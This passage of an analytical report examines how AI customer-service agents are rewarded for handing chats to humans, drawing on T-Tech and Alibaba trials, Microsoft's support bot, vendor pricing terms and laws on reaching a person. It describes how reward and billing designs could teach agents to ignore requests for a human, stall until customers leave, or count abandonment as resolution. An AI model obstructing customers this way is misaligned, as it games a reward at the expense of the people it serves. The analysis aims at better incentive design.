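The keyword rule can also fail customers who ask for a person. It covers only the latest message, so it misses a customer who asked two messages ago and has since sent her friend's phone number. It could also match by accident, for instance when a customer asks about a bonus for changing mobile operator. And when the keywords match, the agent can earn credit for returning the customer to the company's general routing as well as for handing the customer to a human.

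An agent can earn reward for a text answer even when the customer has clearly asked for a human. If a customer writes "operator, please" and the agent replies with accurate facts about her bonus, the reply still earns about 0.27 when the judge treats it as a complete miss, or 0.46 with the full retrieval bonus. Whether the agent earns more by ignoring her request depends on the size of the handoff credit, which the paper doesn't give.

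The set-up keeps the agent from learning to stall until customers give up, because each training conversation stops after the agent's response and nothing the customer does later can affect the reward. The agent could still learn to ignore requests for a human because a text reply is rewarded more than a handoff.

The paper's appendices don't show how often the trained agent ignored a request for an operator. The researchers' offline judge counts an ignored request as an error, but they report only the total for all failures to meet the customer's need. In the main live test, customers asked for an operator in 11.7% of conversations, and an operator took part in 19.2%. Every request may have succeeded, or the two groups may consist largely of different conversations. T-Tech could measure how often requests failed by counting the conversations that contain a request and close without an operator.

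### More text answers, fewer that fit

Before the agents went live, the researchers tested them on 500 past conversations that the old bot had failed to close and an operator had handled. Each agent gave one response in place of the operator's. A language model judged whether the agent's text answers contained unsupported claims or broke a rule, and whether its response met the customer's need, which the researchers call intent match. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate 8,178 conversations that GPT-5.5 had worked through.

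| Agent | Text answers | Text answers with errors | Intent match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.3% | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2% | 13.6% | 80.4% |
| GRPO, factual support only | 77.6% | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| GRPO, coverage only | 81.2% | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| GRPO, support and coverage | 81.2% | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Adding the retrieval bonus | 70.0% | 26.7% | 60.2% |
| Adding a penalty for breaking rules | 79.8% | 17.2% | 59.1% |
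| Giving factual support more weight | 78.2% | 12.3% | 60.5% |
| Replacing the rule penalty with specific checks | 89.3% | 8.1% | 70.5% |
| Adding length penalties (the deployed agent) | 88.9% | 8.6% | 71.5% |

The fine-tuned agent answered 60.2% of these conversations with text, handed off 11.0%, sent 22.9% back to general routing and asked a question in 5.9%. The deployed agent answered 88.9% with text, and the other three outcomes together made up only 11.1%. An operator had handled every one of these conversations, so the deployed agent answered many more cases itself that were of a kind that had previously needed a person. But intent match fell from 80.4% to 71.5%.

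The table suggests that rewarding factual support, rather than the handoff rule, caused that fall. Intent match was high when the reward counted only coverage and low when it counted only factual support. An agent that avoids every claim it can't prove often fails to answer the question. The largest late rise in text answers, from 78.2% to 89.3%, came with a ten-point rise in intent match. Both accompanied a scoring change that replaced a general score for following the rules with ten specific checks, drawn from assessors' comments on 674 answers, and a penalty for missing the customer's need. The researchers didn't test a version without the handoff rule, so the rule's own effect is unknown.

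### The live tests at T-Tech

The first live test ran for nine days and randomly assigned 19,118 customers to the old bot or one of four new agents. The old bot contained 63.3% of conversations, the fine-tuned agent 82.2%, the final GRPO agent 84.4%, and GPT-5.5 85.2%. The handoff rule probably contributed little to the containment rate. GPT-5.5 contained the most conversations without any training on T-Tech's reward, which included the handoff rule, and the fine-tuned agent was only two points behind the GRPO agent despite giving far fewer text answers offline. GRPO had a clearer advantage in accuracy, with assessors finding critical errors in 0.9% of its conversations and 3.1% of the fine-tuned agent's.

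Another GRPO agent, trained partly to write like the operators, had a containment rate of only 78.6%. It had beaten the final agent in 74.2% of offline comparisons against templates of good operator replies, excluding ties. A developer relying on those comparisons would have launched the agent that handed more conversations to people.

The main test compared the final GRPO agent with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side.

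| Measure | Old bot | GRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per customer | 134 s | 93 s |
| Operator time per conversation | 110 s | 72 s |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction (of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. The share of conversations that reached an operator fell by nearly half, but operator time per conversation fell by only 34%, so each remaining handoff must have taken longer. Dividing operator time per conversation by that share gives about five minutes per handoff with the old bot and a little over six with the new agent. A company that estimates its handoff cost before introducing a better agent should therefore expect that cost to rise by roughly a quarter.

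The fall in repeat contact is the best evidence that the new agent solved problems instead of just closing chats. But the gap narrowed from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, because more of the new agent's customers came back for the first time between the second and fifth days. Some may have been told to wait, since T-Tech's rules allow 96 hours for a referral's status to update. A customer who got that answer would have no reason to return within two days. The five-day figure is therefore probably fairer, and it still favours the new agent.

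The drop in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and fewer than 11% of customers in either group left a rating. In four full weeks after the launch, containment rose further, to between 84% and 88%, and average satisfaction was about 4.1. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers may have changed since the test.

At the refund example's prices, the saving in operator time is worth about 26 cents per conversation, and one extra failure per 115 conversations would cancel it. None of the published measures is precise enough to rule out an increase in failures that small, although the repeat contacts suggest that failures fell.

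### Alibaba's supervised agent

The T-Tech tests compared one automated system with others, so they don't show what would have happened if a person had taken each case from the start. Alibaba's trial, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, includes that comparison. It covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. After two weeks of normal work, Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen workers an agent based on a language model for the last 17 days of the month. The agent answered standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats, while the worker supervised it and handled everything else. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

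Two monitoring programs determined when the agent should hand over to a human. One checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and the other for frustration or doubt in the customer's messages. The supervising worker could also step in earlier.

The randomized comparison uses each worker's results before and after the agent was introduced, so it measures the effect of the whole arrangement. On the standard requests, chats became about 15% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points out of 5. Repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but the rise was 2.5 points and significant in a version using hourly data. On the other chats, which workers still handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.09 points, and workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often. Taking work off a person can therefore improve service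 for other customers, and a handoff puts some of that work back. The refund example's $6 includes the longer wait for other customers but not the reduced attention they get from the worker.

To compare different kinds of handoff, the researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of chats | Chat length | Repeat contact | Rating |
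|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

The paper reports increases in chat length of 19.1% and 40.8% for the first two rows, but those figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so the table shows them converted to ordinary percentages. There is only weak evidence that repeat contact fell when workers stepped in first, because the fall is not statistically significant at the usual level.

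### How much a late handoff costs

The matched comparison probably overstates the harm done by late handoffs, because Alibaba didn't assign chats to the four groups at random. The researchers matched chats on the kind of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the histories of the customer and the worker. They couldn't match on whether the customer would become frustrated, and many frustrated customers were probably matched with customers who stayed calm.

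The four effects on ratings, weighted by each group's share of the chats, average −0.45, close to the −0.41 in the randomized comparison. The matching therefore seems about right overall, though errors in different groups could offset each other. About two thirds of the average loss came from chats that nobody took over.

Those chats also make the low ratings from frustrated customers harder to interpret. Customers marked the agent down by 0.86 points even when it finished the chat alone. Frustrated customers' ratings fell by almost the same amount, 0.93 points, so much of that drop may reflect dislike of the agent rather than the timing of the handoff. The six extra repeat contacts per 100 customers are better evidence of harm, because repeat contacts did not rise in the chats the agent finished alone.

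Workers also put slightly less effort into chats they took over when the customer was frustrated. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when a request was beyond the agent's abilities, and a language model rated their conduct as proactive in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. The agent had already handled more than half of the exchanges by the time they took over. The paper suggests that workers held back because they thought the chat could not be saved. Their pay may also have contributed, because for these standard requests it depended only on the number of chats, so workers earned nothing extra for winning back an angry customer.

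The earlier model of stalling used guesses of $1 for the customer's time and $2 for the extra cost of a late handoff. The trial gives rough estimates of both. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, so a 50% increase adds nearly four minutes, or $0.65 if the customer's time is worth $10 an hour. Six more repeat contacts per 100 customers add $0.36 per customer if each costs $6 to handle, or $1.80 if each represents a lost resolution. Both guesses were somewhat high, unless the poor ratings mean customers later take their business elsewhere.

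With these values, another attempt to help a frustrated customer needs a 13 to 26% chance of success to be worthwhile. About 4% is enough when the customer is calm and the delay adds only the extra time in the table's first row. A reward with one fixed charge per attempt can't reflect both cases. The charge should rise when the customer shows signs of frustration, or preferably just before, because some of the harm has already happened by the time the signs appear.

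### A critic that learns from corrections

T-Tech's other system can hand over a single step instead of a whole conversation. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works inside operators' software, where it opens procedures, fills in forms and writes to customers. When its confidence in a step is low, an operator takes that step and the model continues from there. The customer doesn't have to explain her problem again, and one operator can supervise several conversations, so each interruption should burden customers and operators less than a full handoff.

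The model first learned from logs of operators' work. It then suggested actions, which operators either accepted or replaced with their own, and the replacements became further training examples. The operators' decisions also trained a second model, the *critic*, to estimate the chance that an operator would accept a proposed action. The critic checks only actions that can affect the customer, mainly sending a message or ending the chat. If its estimate is below a threshold, the system defers to an operator.

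T-Tech sets the threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the actions that the critic approves, for instance 90%. The target is an average over all approved actions, so the threshold can be lower than the target. If the scores were accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 90% target would put the threshold at 0.80. By Chow's rule, that would be the right threshold if deferring cost a fifth as much as an error and operators never failed. The target therefore implies a handoff price, although T-Tech chose it as a quality standard rather than deriving it from costs.

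The operators' decisions are an imperfect guide to errors. Borovkov and colleagues sorted 9,370 rejected suggestions, had annotators examine samples, and estimated that 37.2% of the suggestions had been acceptable. In many of those cases, the operator only wanted softer wording or an optional check. A critic that learns from these rejections will defer to a human on matters of taste, which has the same effect as setting the handoff price too low. The trained critic was still more precise than the model's own confidence (74.7% against 70.8%).

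Operators accepted 91.7% of the model's suggestions to transfer a chat to another operator, but only 50.8% of its messages to customers. The acceptance rate for transfers doesn't measure how many necessary transfers the model failed to suggest.

### How T-Tech measured the savings

The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. In a seven-day randomized test with about 15,500 customers in each group, operators spent an average of 139 seconds per customer with the system and 227 seconds without automation, a reduction of 39%. Compared with an existing scripted bot, the system reduced operator time by 16% in a 32-day test with about 77,000 customers per group.

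A third test removed the requirement that an operator confirm the end of each session. Time fell from 188 seconds to 150, a 20% reduction. The paper reports 25%, which is the difference divided by the new time instead of the original.

The 45% includes some customers who gave up. If a customer did not reply to the system within a time limit, the session counted as automated and added no operator time. A later message from the same customer started a new session. Operator time is a better measure because T-Tech averaged it per customer, so if a customer came back during the test and an operator helped, that time would count against the system.

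T-Tech also asked trained evaluators to score a random sample of 400 chats a day from 0 to 100, without telling them which system had handled each one. They deducted points for unsolved problems, wrong transfers and failures to escalate. The scores did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the tests. These scores are better evidence of quality than containment is, but Borovkov and colleagues report only the overall result, so a drop in other mistakes could have masked a rise in failures to escalate.

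### No trial varied the price

None of the three trials compared different penalties for handing off to a human while keeping the rest of the system the same. T-Tech's referral agents were trained differently overall, Alibaba used one set of monitoring programs throughout, and Borovkov and colleagues adjusted their threshold without testing a wide range of values. The trials show that agents can take over a large share of support work without an obvious loss of quality, but not whether a higher or lower penalty would have served customers better. They also don't show how large a penalty would make an agent start ignoring requests for a person.

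A company could test this without training several agents. It could give one agent two deferral thresholds, such as 0.65 and 0.75, and assign each customer to one at random. The two groups would receive different treatment only when the agent's estimated chance of success fell between those values. Comparing the groups would show how much human staff improve results where the decision to hand off is closest.

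If a tenth of conversations fall in that range, and the agent solves 70% of them while people solve 95%, the overall resolution rates would differ by 2.5 points. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting that difference takes about 4,100 conversations per group, less than a quarter of the number in T-Tech's main test of its referral agent. The company would have to compare resolution rather than containment, because the lower threshold automatically raises containment.

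## Deployed systems: metrics, contracts, customers and law

Companies seldom publish how much they penalize their support agents for handing a conversation to a human. They do publish how they count resolved conversations and what they charge for them, and both imply a handoff penalty. In some places, the law also requires companies to connect customers to a person regardless of that penalty.

### An unpriced handoff at Microsoft

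The Microsoft Virtual Agent gave first-line support for Windows, Office, Xbox and other products. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) lists three signals the agent could have learned from: which suggestion a customer clicked, whether the customer said it had solved the problem, and whether the customer asked for a human. The paper describes a request for a human as a negative reward directly related to the cost of running a call centre. But the team only monitored these requests and did not train the agent to reduce them. Two years later, Sajeev and colleagues described the same general practice.

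The reward came from the survey instead, with 1 for a yes and −1 for a no. The developers trained only on the minority of sessions in which the customer answered the question. In one live test, about 94,000 of 473,000 sessions had a survey answer.

A customer who asked for a person without answering the survey therefore had no effect on training. Suppose 100 customers see a printer guide. Ten say it worked, none say it failed, and 60 ask for a person. Another 100 see a driver update. Thirty say it worked, 10 say it failed, and 10 ask for a person. The average reward per survey answer is 1 for the guide and 0.5 for the update, so the agent would learn to prefer the guide, although it sends six times as many people to the call centre. These figures are invented, but nothing in the survey reward would prevent such a result.

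Escalation did affect which versions of the agent reached customers. Before a live test, a new version had to beat the existing one on estimates based on the survey and on *deflection* (keeping customers from going on to a human). During live tests, the team also watched for a harmful rise in escalations. The launch decision therefore included a penalty for handoffs, but nobody wrote down how large it was.

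Sajeev and colleagues compared their learned agent with the original hand-written rules. The learned agent did better on the survey, but the rules led to fewer escalations to a human, so a high enough penalty on escalation could have favoured the older, worse system. The team thinks the learned agent escalated more because it more often recognised that it had no matching solution.

For one live test, Sajeev and colleagues trained the agent to reduce escalations as well as to earn good survey answers. Compared with the existing agent, the share of surveyed customers who said their problem was solved rose by 4.7%, and escalations fell by 2.3%. But "self-help success" fell by 1.7%. This measure counts sessions in which the agent gave an answer and the customer neither went to a human nor marked the answer as unhelpful. If escalations and apparent successes both became rarer, more sessions must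 have ended with no answer or with one that the customer rejected. Some customers who no longer reached a human may have left without help. Sajeev and colleagues call the result promising, but they don't report the weight they put on escalation, so readers can't work out the handoff price.

Karampatziakis and colleagues kept a few *business rules* separate from anything the agent could learn. One of the most important was that when a customer asked outright for a human, the system had to respect the request and could take no other action. The agent could try different policies only within these rules, so the reward could not override a request that the system recognised.

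### When a customer falls silent

Self-help success counts silence after an answer as success, which Microsoft's tests show can be misleading. One version of the agent suggested solutions to people who opened the help window from the Windows settings. It raised self-help success in its first live test, so Microsoft gave it to nearly everyone and kept a small group on the old suggestions for comparison. Over time, its lead in self-help success shrank but did not disappear, while the share of surveyed customers whose problem was solved fell below the comparison group's. The team trusted the survey and replaced the version, which it would have kept if it had tracked only self-help success.

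Many companies now buy an agent instead of building one, so their managers see results counted by the vendor's rules. We can compare vendors' rules using the earlier example of the customer whose refund went to a closed card and who gave up on the chat.

Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, sells an agent called Fin. Sher sets out its terms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. If a customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" and charges the company using Fin $0.99, even if the customer left because the answer frustrated her. For companies that use Fin with another vendor's help desk, Fin's terms set the waiting period at 24 hours. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but presumably not if she phones a clerk two days later, because the call is a separate conversation.

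HubSpot, a rival, charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. My AskAI's *HubSpot Breeze AI Pricing Explained*, a blog post from a competing vendor, quotes HubSpot's definition of a resolved conversation as one where the agent provided support and nobody handed the conversation to a human within 72 hours. The chat with the customer whose card was closed would also count as resolved under this definition, unless a worker took it over in that time.

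Zendesk has used a stricter test since May 2026. It also waits 72 hours, but then a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent dealt with the request. If the conversation passes, Zendesk calls it a "verified resolution" and deducts its cost from the company's allowance. If it fails, Zendesk calls it "contained" and charges nothing. The refund chat should fail, because the customer's last message raises a problem that the agent ignored. But the check can't detect when an agent promises a refund that never arrives, because the model reads only the conversation.

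Copilot Studio, Microsoft's current tool for building agents, also distinguishes two kinds of resolution. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* describes a session as "resolved confirmed" if the customer confirms success. For agents that plan their steps with a language model, a session is "resolved implied" if it times out while the agent isn't waiting for the customer to reply. The refund chat would probably be an implied resolution. The split lets a manager see how much of the resolution rate comes from sessions where the customer never confirmed success. Even a "confirmed" session may not have been confirmed by the customer, because a developer can program a tool to set that label.

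Copilot Studio also divides escalations by cause. Some follow a rule the company set, such as sending any money transfer above $25,000 to a person. Others follow repeated failures or a customer's explicit request. A company with a containment target could use these labels to exclude rule-based handoffs and customer requests from the target. But Microsoft counts a session as escalated whether or not the customer reaches a live worker, so the label doesn't show whether anyone answered.

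### A question that costs the vendor money

Unlike silence after an answer, silence after a question counts as abandonment under Fin's terms, and Intercom charges nothing. This is sensible, because nobody can claim that a question solved the problem, but it means Intercom earns more when the agent guesses than when it asks. If 20% of customers leave after the next message whatever it contains, asking a clarifying question first loses Intercom about 20 cents in charges per conversation. An agent rewarded on billing would learn to ask fewer questions, even useful ones.

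A more troubling rule applies to customers who have already asked for a person. Companies can have Fin collect information before it connects them. Sher explains that if such a customer then goes quiet without supplying the information, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. According to the same page, there is no charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point, so the terms appear to conflict. The version for other help desks has no exception for information collection, and a conversation counts as unresolved if the customer has asked for a person. Under terms Intercom has published for voice calls, it doesn't charge when a caller asks for a person or gives up during the transfer.

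Where it applies, the exception wrongly counts an abandonment as a resolution, which rewards the vendor for obstructing customers. If 40% of customers leave when an agent stalls, as guessed earlier, the vendor would earn about 40 cents on average each time the agent met a request for a person with more questions, and nothing for an immediate handoff.

### What a per-resolution contract pays for

A contract of this kind gives the company and its vendor different ideal thresholds. Suppose the company in the refund example pays $0.99 for each resolution by the agent and nothing for a handoff. It gains $30 from a resolution but keeps only $29.01 if the agent does the work. A handoff is still worth $22.50. The company therefore does better with a handoff when

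p < 22.50 / 29.01 ≈ 0.78.

The fee raises the threshold slightly from 0.75 because it makes human workers cheaper by comparison. Even if the vendor also charges for every failure, the threshold is about 0.78.

The vendor earns an average of p × $0.99 from an answer, or more if some customers go silent after a failed answer, and nothing from a handoff. If we ignore its computing costs, it earns the most when the agent never hands off. This is the obvious reward, scaled to $0.99 instead of $30, and it implies the same handoff price of $28.50.

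A fee for handoffs can remove the disagreement. If the vendor earns g per handoff, it prefers to hand off when p × $0.99 is less than g. Setting g at three quarters of $0.99, or about $0.74, puts the vendor's threshold at 0.75. The company pays this fee, which lowers its own best threshold from 0.78 to 0.75, so both sides want the same policy. This assumes that the vendor charges only for real resolutions.

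| Vendor earns per resolution | Vendor earns per handoff | Vendor gains by handing off | Implied handoff price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99 | $0 | never | $28.50 |
| $0.99 | $0.74 | when p is below 0.75 | about $6 |
| $0.99 | $0.99 | always, unless success is certain | −$1.50 |

Fin's terms contain both the top and the bottom row. Intercom charges nothing if Fin hands over because the customer asked or seemed frustrated, or because of a general rule that the company using Fin set for all conversations. But it charges $0.99 for a "Procedure handoff", in which Fin follows a set of steps that the company designed to end with a person. Intercom used to charge for "resolutions" and now charges for "outcomes", which include these handoffs. It says this changes the terminology but not the fundamentals of its pricing. For Procedure handoffs, though, the usual incentive is reversed, because Intercom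 is paid when Fin hands over.

Whether a handoff is billed can depend on how the business sets it up, even when the customer's problem and the specialist's work are the same. A bank that wants every fraud report to go to a specialist pays $0.99 each time if it writes this into a Procedure, but nothing if it makes it a general rule.

HubSpot's change of terms had a larger effect on incentives. According to My AskAI, HubSpot charged $1.00 per conversation until April 2026, whether or not the agent resolved it, so it had no direct financial reason to avoid handoffs. Under the new terms it earns $0.50 from a resolution and loses that if a person takes over. Buyers benefit because they no longer pay for failures that end with a worker, but HubSpot now has a direct reason to avoid handoffs.

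Other vendors have made the same choice. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, reports that Salesforce charges for its Help Agent only when the agent resolves an issue without a human. Sierra, which builds agents for large businesses, charges nothing for an escalation in most cases, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, which concludes, "Our incentives are aligned." That claim is fair for problems the agent can solve, but if the agent would solve a problem half the time and a person almost always, the buyer in the refund example gains $7.50 from a handoff while Sierra loses an expected fee.

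Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) helps explain why vendors find it hard to charge for handoffs. It argues that paying for outcomes works only if the software is highly autonomous and clearly responsible for the result. A good handoff meets neither condition, because a person finishes the job and it would be hard to establish how much the agent's summary contributed. Sierra does offer to charge by the conversation for agents that mainly greet and route customers, which would avoid the problem.

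### Does the contract reach the agent?

These terms concern what the vendor earns and don't show that any vendor trains its agent on revenue. Fin escalates by default when a customer asks for a human or shows frustration. The contract could still influence the agent indirectly, for instance if the vendor's engineers choose between two versions by their resolution rates. Intercom's published resolution rate is the share of conversations that Fin resolves without a human, including assumed resolutions.

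Fear of losing the account discourages stalling. A company with 10,000 conversations a month and a 60% resolution rate pays Intercom $5,940. At 40 cents per stalled request, the vendor would have to stall about 15,000 requests to earn as much as one month of that contract. A vendor that expected its customers to notice would have little reason to stall. But a buyer who looks only at the resolution rate wouldn't notice, because stalling raises it.

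Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest post by the vendor CallMiner, argues that a contract that defines success as the absence of a transfer rewards the "aggressive gatekeeper". Its evidence is one attempt to cancel a subscription, in which the chatbot acknowledged that the end date looked wrong, repeated its explanation several times, and transferred the customer only on demand. The author guesses that a containment metric was to blame, which is plausible, but a badly designed bot with no target could behave the same way.

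CallMiner proposes paying the vendor for usage, so that it has no reason to avoid transfers. The post points out that the buyer would then pay for every minute the bot spends looping, and would want it to hand over sooner. But the vendor would earn money from those same minutes. At a hypothetical rate of 10 cents a minute, six minutes of looping would earn the vendor 60 cents, more than the 40 cents from stalling under the $0.99 contract.

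Zendesk's plans create a different distortion because they include a monthly budget for resolutions, for example $200 for a company with 20 workers on the Suite Enterprise plan. When the budget runs out, the company can pay for more resolutions or let the agent pause, which sends more requests to human workers. A company that chooses the pause should spend its budget on the requests where the agent has the greatest advantage over a person, and hand off the rest even early in the month. The budget therefore has the opposite effect to a containment target and lowers the handoff price. The size of the reduction depends on the cost of a verified resolution, for which Zendesk refers customers to its sales team.

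### Two companies that changed their minds

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice agent, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the roles.

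The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week seems small compared with the 45 jobs cut. Those calls would occupy roughly 12 full-time workers at the US averages of seven minutes a call and about half of paid time spent talking. To keep 45 people busy, the calls would have to last about 25 minutes each. The bank's calls may well be longer than the US average, and some of the 45 may have done other work, so this doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong from the start.

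The case shows that a large bank overestimated how much labour its agent had saved, but not that the agent obstructed anyone. The bank didn't publish the agent's handoff rule, how many callers asked for a person, or how many of them reached one. The agent could have contained callers who then rang back, handed over more calls than the bank expected, or done its job while calls rose for some other reason.

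Even so, a bad forecast of this kind affects the handoff price, because handoffs cost far more when a team is near capacity. A company that cuts staff based on expected containment can make handoffs so expensive that avoiding them is the right policy, at least until it hires again.

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person. Siemiatkowski came close to admitting that the handoff price had been too high. But this is one executive's account of his own company, and he didn't say how much worse the service had become or what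 share of customers had failed to reach a person.

### What customers tell surveys

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with customer service easier, and 87% said that companies using it should treat a way to reach a human as essential. People unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

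The 87% figure is weak evidence of how often people would use the option. In T-Tech's main live test, customers asked for an operator in only 11.7% of conversations. If 87% of customers insisted on a person, an honest agent could contain at most 13% of conversations. People can consider the option essential and still rarely use it. The question also mentioned no drawback, and some of the 87% might have answered differently if access to a human meant a longer queue or a higher bill.

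Another Gartner release (2026) reports that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The refund example leaves out the cost of a failure that leads a customer to take even her easy requests to a worker. If the agent would solve her next request 85% of the time, taking it to a worker instead loses $3. If 73% of customers did this once after a failure, the average loss would be $2.19 per failure, which would raise the deferral threshold from 0.75 to about 0.77. The effect is modest unless customers avoid the agent for several requests.

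People may also be more forgiving than they claim. Stated willingness was a poor guide to behaviour in the same survey, where 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, but only 7% had used one. Gartner attributes the gap to bad past experiences. Some companies presumably didn't offer a chatbot, which must also explain part of the gap, because the question asked what people would have done if the company had provided one. A company that wants to know how many customers return after a failure would do better to count them in its own records.

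### When the law sets the limit

When customers have a legal right to reach a person, designers must obey a limit instead of choosing a reward value for the handoff. Microsoft adopted the same kind of limit voluntarily through its business rule.

In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers a right to reach a human when they buy financial services, such as loans and insurance, at a distance from a company that uses online tools such as chatbots. A consumer may request and obtain human intervention before she signs the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026. Companies have to follow the national laws that implement the directive, which may differ in detail.

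Suppose a woman asks an insurer's chatbot whether a travel policy covers her heart condition. If she wants to discuss it with a person before buying, the insurer has to provide one, even if the chatbot has a 99% chance of answering correctly. If she buys the policy and later asks about a late claim, her right to a person depends on whether the case is justified. An agent trained with a high handoff price shouldn't decide that. The directive wouldn't cover the customer with the missing coffee-machine refund, because she bought no financial service.

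Consumers have the right to "obtain" a person as well as to request one, so a company that accepts the request and then stalls has not complied. The directive also requires member states to act against manipulative online design. One practice it lists is asking consumers again for a choice they have already made, which seems to describe an agent that keeps offering help to someone who wants a human. But each state needs to address only one of the listed practices, so some may not have addressed this one.

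Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025 of 26 December 2025, applies much more widely, covering large companies in general as well as suppliers of basic services such as energy and transport. Companies may not rely solely on automated answering, and a customer who telephones can ask for a person. Companies should answer 95% of calls for personal attention within three minutes on average. They have 12 months to adapt, until late December 2026.

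The speed standard limits how many calls a team can take. In the earlier example, ten workers share one queue and each finish ten cases an hour. With 80 callers an hour, the usual queue formula predicts that they answer about 85% within three minutes. To meet the 95% standard, they can take only 70 an hour. The company has to hire more workers or have the agent keep ten more callers an hour, and the agent can't keep callers who have asked for a person. With 80 callers an hour, eleven workers would answer 94.5% in time, just short of the standard, and twelve would answer 98%.

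The Spanish rules therefore raise the penalty for handoffs that customers didn't request and exclude requested ones from the calculation. Until the company has hired enough people, the extra penalty on unrequested handoffs reflects a real shortage of workers. A developer who applied it to requested handoffs too would be training the agent to break the law.

A company that treats fines as a cost of doing business can turn the limit back into a price. Under the worst of the four rewards compared earlier, stalling a request earned $16 more than honouring it. If one stalled request in 1,000 led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $16,000 to remove that gain. If the right is built into the software as a fixed rule, its protection doesn't depend on how often regulators catch violations.

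The United States has moved more slowly at the federal level. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not issued the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. As introduced, it would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States.

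The location requirement would make handoffs more expensive for companies that now send them abroad. If it added $2 to the $6 handoff cost, the best threshold for unrequested handoffs would drop from 0.75 to 0.68. Customers who know to ask for a person would have a stronger right to one, but the agent would be rewarded for keeping more of those who don't ask.
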